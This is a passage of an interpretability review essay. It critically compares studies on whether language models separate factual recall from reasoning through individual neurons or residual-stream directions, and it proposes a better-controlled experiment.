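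Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, use only five questions per task to choose neurons. They shuffle the answer options to reduce the influence of lucky guesses, and discard neurons that strongly help on one question and strongly hinder on another. They also keep neurons that consistently lower the probability of the correct answer, which Han and colleagues leave out. But a neuron can qualify even if it is important on only one question.

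In an earlier study, *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) also found that a neuron's role changes between examples. They gave several multilingual models the same reasoning, factual recall and question-answering inputs in ten languages, and recorded whether each neuron was active at the last token in all ten languages, several, one or none. In BLOOMZ 7B, almost no neuron kept the same one of these four types on every example of a task. Researchers who had previously sorted neurons into language-specific and shared ones had assumed that a neuron's type was fixed. Switching off the neurons active in all ten languages reduced performance by up to 91.6%.

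Requiring a neuron to keep the same type on every example is very strict, because a neuron that keeps its type 99% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of keeping it on all of 500 independent examples. Wang and colleagues also found that more neurons were active in several but not all languages when they included more languages. Their definition guarantees this, because a neuron that is active in two languages and inactive in a third stays in this group whether or not it is active in a fourth.

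### Neurons that a task uses and neurons that signal it

Each minimal pair comes from a single task, so these lists can miss neurons that indicate which task it is and can include neurons that don't. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for an object that floats, 1 for an object that sinks and 2 on social questions. If the output depends on this neuron, it can appear on the list for the floating task. But if half of the objects float, its average activation is 2 on both tasks, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

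Different lists may therefore reflect only the words in the prompts. A prompt about an iron chain in a swimming pool could activate neurons for weight and water, and a prompt about an insult could activate neurons for emotions, even if no neuron signals which kind of reasoning the prompt requires.

Han and colleagues suggest why training might separate domains even without such a signal. The end of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of people's motives and knowledge of how bullets travel at the same time. If these computations used the same neurons, they could interfere, and learning to do one better could disrupt the others. This explanation agrees with the toy models of superposition, in which features interfere most when they are often active together. But the researchers did not vary how often different kinds of reasoning occurred together in training, so it remains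 untested.

Han and colleagues also describe work from 2025 in which AlKhamissi and others looked for such signals by comparing activity between conditions, a method borrowed from neuroscience. They found units in language models that were selective for language, and showed that the models needed them for language tasks. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. A later study by AlKhamissi and others found neurons that responded to different forms of reasoning, but did not test whether these groups of neurons overlapped or whether the model needed them for the tasks.

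## Are recall and reasoning separated by neurons or by directions?

Minimal pairs within one task cancel any signal that marks the task, so a search for a recall or reasoning signal has to compare recall questions with reasoning questions directly. Two studies from 2025 did this. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* reports the difference in single neurons, attention heads and layers. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports it as one direction in the residual stream.

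### A third of all neurons

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions about countries, capitals and continents. It used a rank test to compare each neuron's values at the last token between the two sets. A neuron counted as task-specific if p was below 0.0001 after a Bonferroni correction and the absolute value of Cohen's d was above 1. Of the model's 530,432 neurons, 163,058 (31%) met both criteria, and in layer 4 the share was 63%.

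A third of the network is too many neurons to be a small dedicated set, and the test was also much stricter than a d of 1 suggests. If the correction covered all the neurons, each one needed an uncorrected p below about 2 in ten billion. With 30 prompts per condition, there are 900 ways to pair a recall prompt with a reasoning prompt, and the usual version of the test reaches that p only if the same condition has the higher value in about 98% of the pairs. For normal distributions, that is a d of about 2.9. So each of these 163,058 neurons must have separated the two conditions almost perfectly by itself.

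Such a strong and widespread difference probably comes from the wording. A typical recall question, "What is the capital of France?", has six words, and the matching reasoning question has 17. The reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. All the questions in a condition follow a template, so the wording hardly varies within a condition but differs greatly between the two.

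The results for attention heads fit this explanation. The researchers classified 583 of 784 heads as specialised, with an average effect size of 6.8. One of their measures was entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more widely. A head that attends equally to n words has an entropy of ln n, which is 1.79 for six words and 2.83 for 17. Even a head unaffected by the content of the question would therefore look specialised.

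The reasoning question also contains its own answer, so the model can copy "Europe" from the prompt without knowing any geography, whereas it has to answer the recall question from memory. The experiment may therefore have compared recall with copying rather than with reasoning. The kinds of answer also differ, since the recall questions ask for capitals and the reasoning questions ask for continents. The paper also describes synthetic puzzles inspired by the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver has to discover a rule. Mixing these with factual questions would add differences in subject, vocabulary and difficulty.

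Another problem is that the researchers recorded the output of the gate projection, Gx, instead of the neuron's full activation, which in a gated MLP is the product of φ(Gx) and Wx. If Wx is close to zero, the neuron adds almost nothing to the residual stream even when φ(Gx) is large. The 31% is therefore the share of neurons whose gates differ, and the share whose output differs could be higher or lower.

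Cross-validation doesn't remove these doubts. The researchers picked the 50 most task-specific neurons using all 60 questions, then checked whether each kept its preference in subsets of those questions. All 50 did, but any neuron that responds to the template would also pass this check.

The causal evidence differs between versions of the paper. One version reports that ablation lowered performance by 15% and 14% on the matching task, by 2% to 3% on the other task and by 2% for random controls. This looks like a double dissociation, but the ablation removed layers, heads and neurons together, so the neurons may have contributed nothing to it. If the researchers measured accuracy on 30 questions per task, a 15% drop is four or five questions, and a 2% to 3% drop is less than one. Another version mentions similar drops in its abstract, but calls the ablation evidence inconclusive in its conclusion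 and leaves systematic ablation to future work. The abstracts also name two or three model families, although the experiments used only the one Qwen model.

### One direction in four model families

Hong and colleagues used a much wider range of questions and models. They studied Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, each before and after instruction tuning. Their reasoning questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MGSM (the same kind of problem in ten other languages) and part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Their memory questions came from PopQA (short factual questions), the humanities part of the Chinese test C-Eval and the rest of MMLU-Pro.

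At each layer, they averaged the residual stream at the last token of the question and took the difference:

r = mean over reasoning questions − mean over memory questions

In the middle layers, reasoning questions mostly pointed along r and memory questions mostly pointed the opposite way. To test whether r affects the answers, the researchers added a multiple of it to every token's vector at one layer:

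h′ = h + αr

They used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for memory questions, and tuned its size on separate validation questions. These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model (before instruction tuning) | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA | C-Eval humanities | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
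| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The gains over the unmodified model average 7.8 points on the two MMLU-Pro columns and 2.0 points on the others. These comparisons don't include a random direction of the same length with an equally well-tuned α, so some of the gain could come from the tuning. For example, a small push in any of many directions might make a model keep to the answer format.

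Varying α in both directions on the same questions gives more convincing evidence. As α rose above zero, all four models improved on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, which contains 5,000 variants of GSM8K problems with changed numbers and other details. As α fell below zero, they got worse on GSM-Symbolic but better on the memory part of MMLU-Pro. General damage to the models would not improve one task while harming the other. Scores fell less on GSM8K than on its variants, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the models having seen some GSM8K problems in training.

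Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They collected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and whose position along r contradicted their label. Moving the activations to the labelled side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But accuracy could not have fallen, because they had selected only wrong answers, and a random guess among ten options is right 10% of the time.

The direction r may track numbers in the text rather than reasoning. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 to 1, and questions above 0.5 counted as reasoning. Its instructions were to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, so a direction that only detected numbers would agree with the labels quite well. It would also separate GSM8K from PopQA in any language. Three of the paper's authors scored 100 questions themselves and agreed closely with GPT-4o, but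 they followed the same instructions. Testing r on recall questions full of numbers and on logic puzzles without any would show whether it follows the numbers or the reasoning.

Even if r follows reasoning, the method can't show that the contrast is one-dimensional in the model, because subtracting one average from another always gives a single vector. If reasoning questions differ from memory questions in the numbers they contain, their topic and their format, and each difference has its own direction, r is the sum of the three.

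### What later studies found

In the closest later test, Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B. Prompt length alone had separated an earlier, unmatched set with an AUC of 0.994. Nabi therefore matched the two groups' lengths, which lowered this to 0.66. The results for the matched prompts were:

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUC |
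|---|---|---|
| Prompt length only | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Words in the prompt only | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 99.75% | 1.000 |
| Probe on all 1,024 coordinates | 99.75% | 1.000 |

The direction replicates as a classifier, but of 400 prompts, it classifies only 15 more correctly than the word-based classifier does. Nabi argues that the contrast is effectively one-dimensional because the full probe does no better than a single direction. But the single direction gets only one prompt wrong, so the full probe has almost no room to improve. In the middle layers, the difference in means and the probe's direction both classified nearly perfectly, although their cosine similarity was as low as about 0.73, so high accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses.

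Nabi also compared the model with a publicly available version trained by *GRPO*, a reinforcement learning method that rewards answers that are better than others to the same prompt. The two groups remained just as separable, but the directions before and after training had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees.

Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found almost no such rotation. When they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters using a modified form of GRPO, the direction turned by only 5.8 and 4.9 degrees. They used a low learning rate and a more varied set of questions, and measured the direction at the final layer throughout training. Nabi averaged over all layers and used a model that someone else had trained, so other differences in training may have added to the rotation. The disagreement matters for anyone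 who wants to find a reasoning direction once and keep using it.

Xia and colleagues used the direction to adjust rewards in training, giving extra reward to novel answers on its reasoning side and less to those on its memory side. After this training, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 83.0% of 500 mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 77.4% after ordinary GRPO. They tested several simplified versions of the method, but none that replaced the direction with a random one, so the gain doesn't show that the direction represents reasoning. By their measure, only 60% of that model's answers to problems from a difficult mathematics contest were on the reasoning side. It seems unlikely that the model answered many of these problems from memory, so the side an answer falls on is probably a poor test of reasoning.

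Tasks that look like reasoning also don't all behave alike. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied directions in the MLP weights of OLMo 2 7B instead of its activations. They ranked the directions by curvature, which is how sharply the average prediction loss over a large sample of text changes when the weights move. Removing the low-curvature directions made the model worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but largely spared logical reasoning and questions whose answers were in the prompt. Arithmetic behaved like recall here, although Hong and colleagues used arithmetic word problems as examples of reasoning. The questions with answers in the prompt also resemble the reasoning questions given to Qwen2.5, which supports the suspicion that the Qwen2.5 questions tested reading.

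*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) controlled the wording far better than the other studies. The researchers trained models to associate each name with a fixed colour, such as Vicky with red, and then gave them a list of facts that implied Vicky's colour was crimson. Reordering the facts sometimes changed the model's answer from the inferred colour to the memorised one, which produced pairs of prompts with the same words, one answered by inference and the other from memory. Shifting the coordinates that differed most between the two kinds of prompt made a GPT-2 model switch from memory to inference in 83.7% of cases and from inference to memory in 35.8%.

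However, these coordinates belong to the vector after the feed-forward block and a normalisation step, so they are not neurons in the sense used here. The model was also about to give different answers to the two prompts in each pair. In the arithmetic task, the memorised answer was a special code and the inferred answer was a number, so a coordinate could separate recall from reasoning by representing the upcoming answer. The steering may then have worked by promoting that answer directly.

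### How both results could hold at once

A direction in the residual stream and a large number of selective neurons are compatible, because neurons both write to the stream and read from it. Let r̂ be the direction r scaled to length 1, and let vᵢ be the column of the down-projection through which neuron i writes. If the neuron's average activation differs by Δhᵢ between the two conditions, its MLP block moves the stream along r̂ by

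Σ Δhᵢ (r̂ · vᵢ)

One neuron with a Δh of 4 and an overlap r̂ · v of 0.5 moves the stream by 2 along r. Together, 1,000 neurons with a Δh of 0.02 and an overlap of 0.1 move it just as far. If each of these has a standard deviation of 0.1, its d is only 0.2, too small to call it a reasoning neuron. The resulting direction can still separate the conditions well, because pooling many weak signals averages out their independent noise. Finding r therefore doesn't tell us whether one neuron or thousands produced it, and attention heads may also have contributed.

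The strong selectivity of neurons in Qwen2.5 is easier to explain by looking at how neurons read the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the gate of neuron i computes Gᵢ · x, so if switching templates shifts the stream by r, it shifts the gate by Gᵢ · r. If the gate weights were random, these shifts would follow a bell curve across neurons, and about 32% would be more than one standard deviation from zero. If a shift of that size were just enough to pass the significance test, about a third of the neurons would pass without having specialised in anything. This share is close to the reported 31% because of the threshold chosen here, and a larger r would produce a larger share. But the example shows how a single difference in the stream can make many neurons look task-specific. Repeating the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, as in the study of BERT and film reviews, would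 show how many neurons pass for this reason.

### An experiment that would decide

The prompts have to differ in the number of steps and in as little else as possible. For example:

- On which continent is the country whose name is France?
- On which continent is the country whose capital is Paris?

Both questions have ten words and the answer "Europe", but the second requires an extra step. To rule out neurons that merely respond to the word "capital", the researcher would include many other relations, such as currencies and national anthems, and reserve some relations for the final test. Some recall questions should also contain "capital", as in "What is the capital of the country whose name is France?"

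The model may still have learned that Paris is in Europe as a single fact. Invented facts, which Huang and colleagues used in a different form, would solve this problem. A researcher could train one copy of a model on two groups of invented cities. The training data would include the continent of each city in the first group, but only the country of each city in the second group, along with the continent of each country. A second copy would be trained with the groups swapped, so the same question about the same city would need one step in one copy and two in the other. Models often fail to combine facts they learned separately, so the analysis should include only cities for which both copies answer correctly.

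The researcher would divide the relations into three sets. They would use the first to calculate r and rank the neurons by their activation, measured after the nonlinearity and the multiplication by Wx. They would use the second to choose the layer and the size of the intervention, and the third for the final test. Detecting weakly selective neurons would take far more than 30 prompts per condition.

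On the test questions, the researcher would compare two interventions. One moves the stream along r by the average difference between the conditions. The other moves only the top k neurons, each by its own average difference, with k increasing from 1 to 10,000 or more. If the extra step depends on a signal carried by r, moving two-step questions towards the recall average should reduce the correct continent's lead over the others. Applying a shift of the same size to one-step questions would show whether the damage is specific to two-step questions.

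Each intervention needs its own controls. The control for the neurons is a set of equal size from the same layers, with similar activity and a similar total effect on the residual stream. The controls for r are a random direction of the same length and a direction that separates two irrelevant wordings. The researcher would also apply the interventions and controls to unrelated tasks such as code, translation and copying from the prompt. Arithmetic and social reasoning should form a separate test, because Han and colleagues found that different kinds of reasoning share few of their most important neurons.

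The possible results would have different meanings:

| Effect on the test questions | Effect on unrelated tasks | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred neurons reproduce most of the effect of r | No more than the controls | A small dedicated set |
| A few hundred neurons reproduce most of the effect of r | Clear damage | A small shared set |
| Only many thousands of neurons reproduce it | No more than the controls | A large dedicated set |
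| Only many thousands of neurons reproduce it | Clear damage | A direction written by many shared neurons |
| r works, but no number of neurons reproduces it | Either | Attention heads write most of the signal |
| Neither does more than its controls | Either | No sign of a general signal at this point in the model |

The last result would suggest that the earlier studies mainly detected differences in wording, numbers or subject matter. It would not rule out a signal at an earlier token, or one that backup components can replace.
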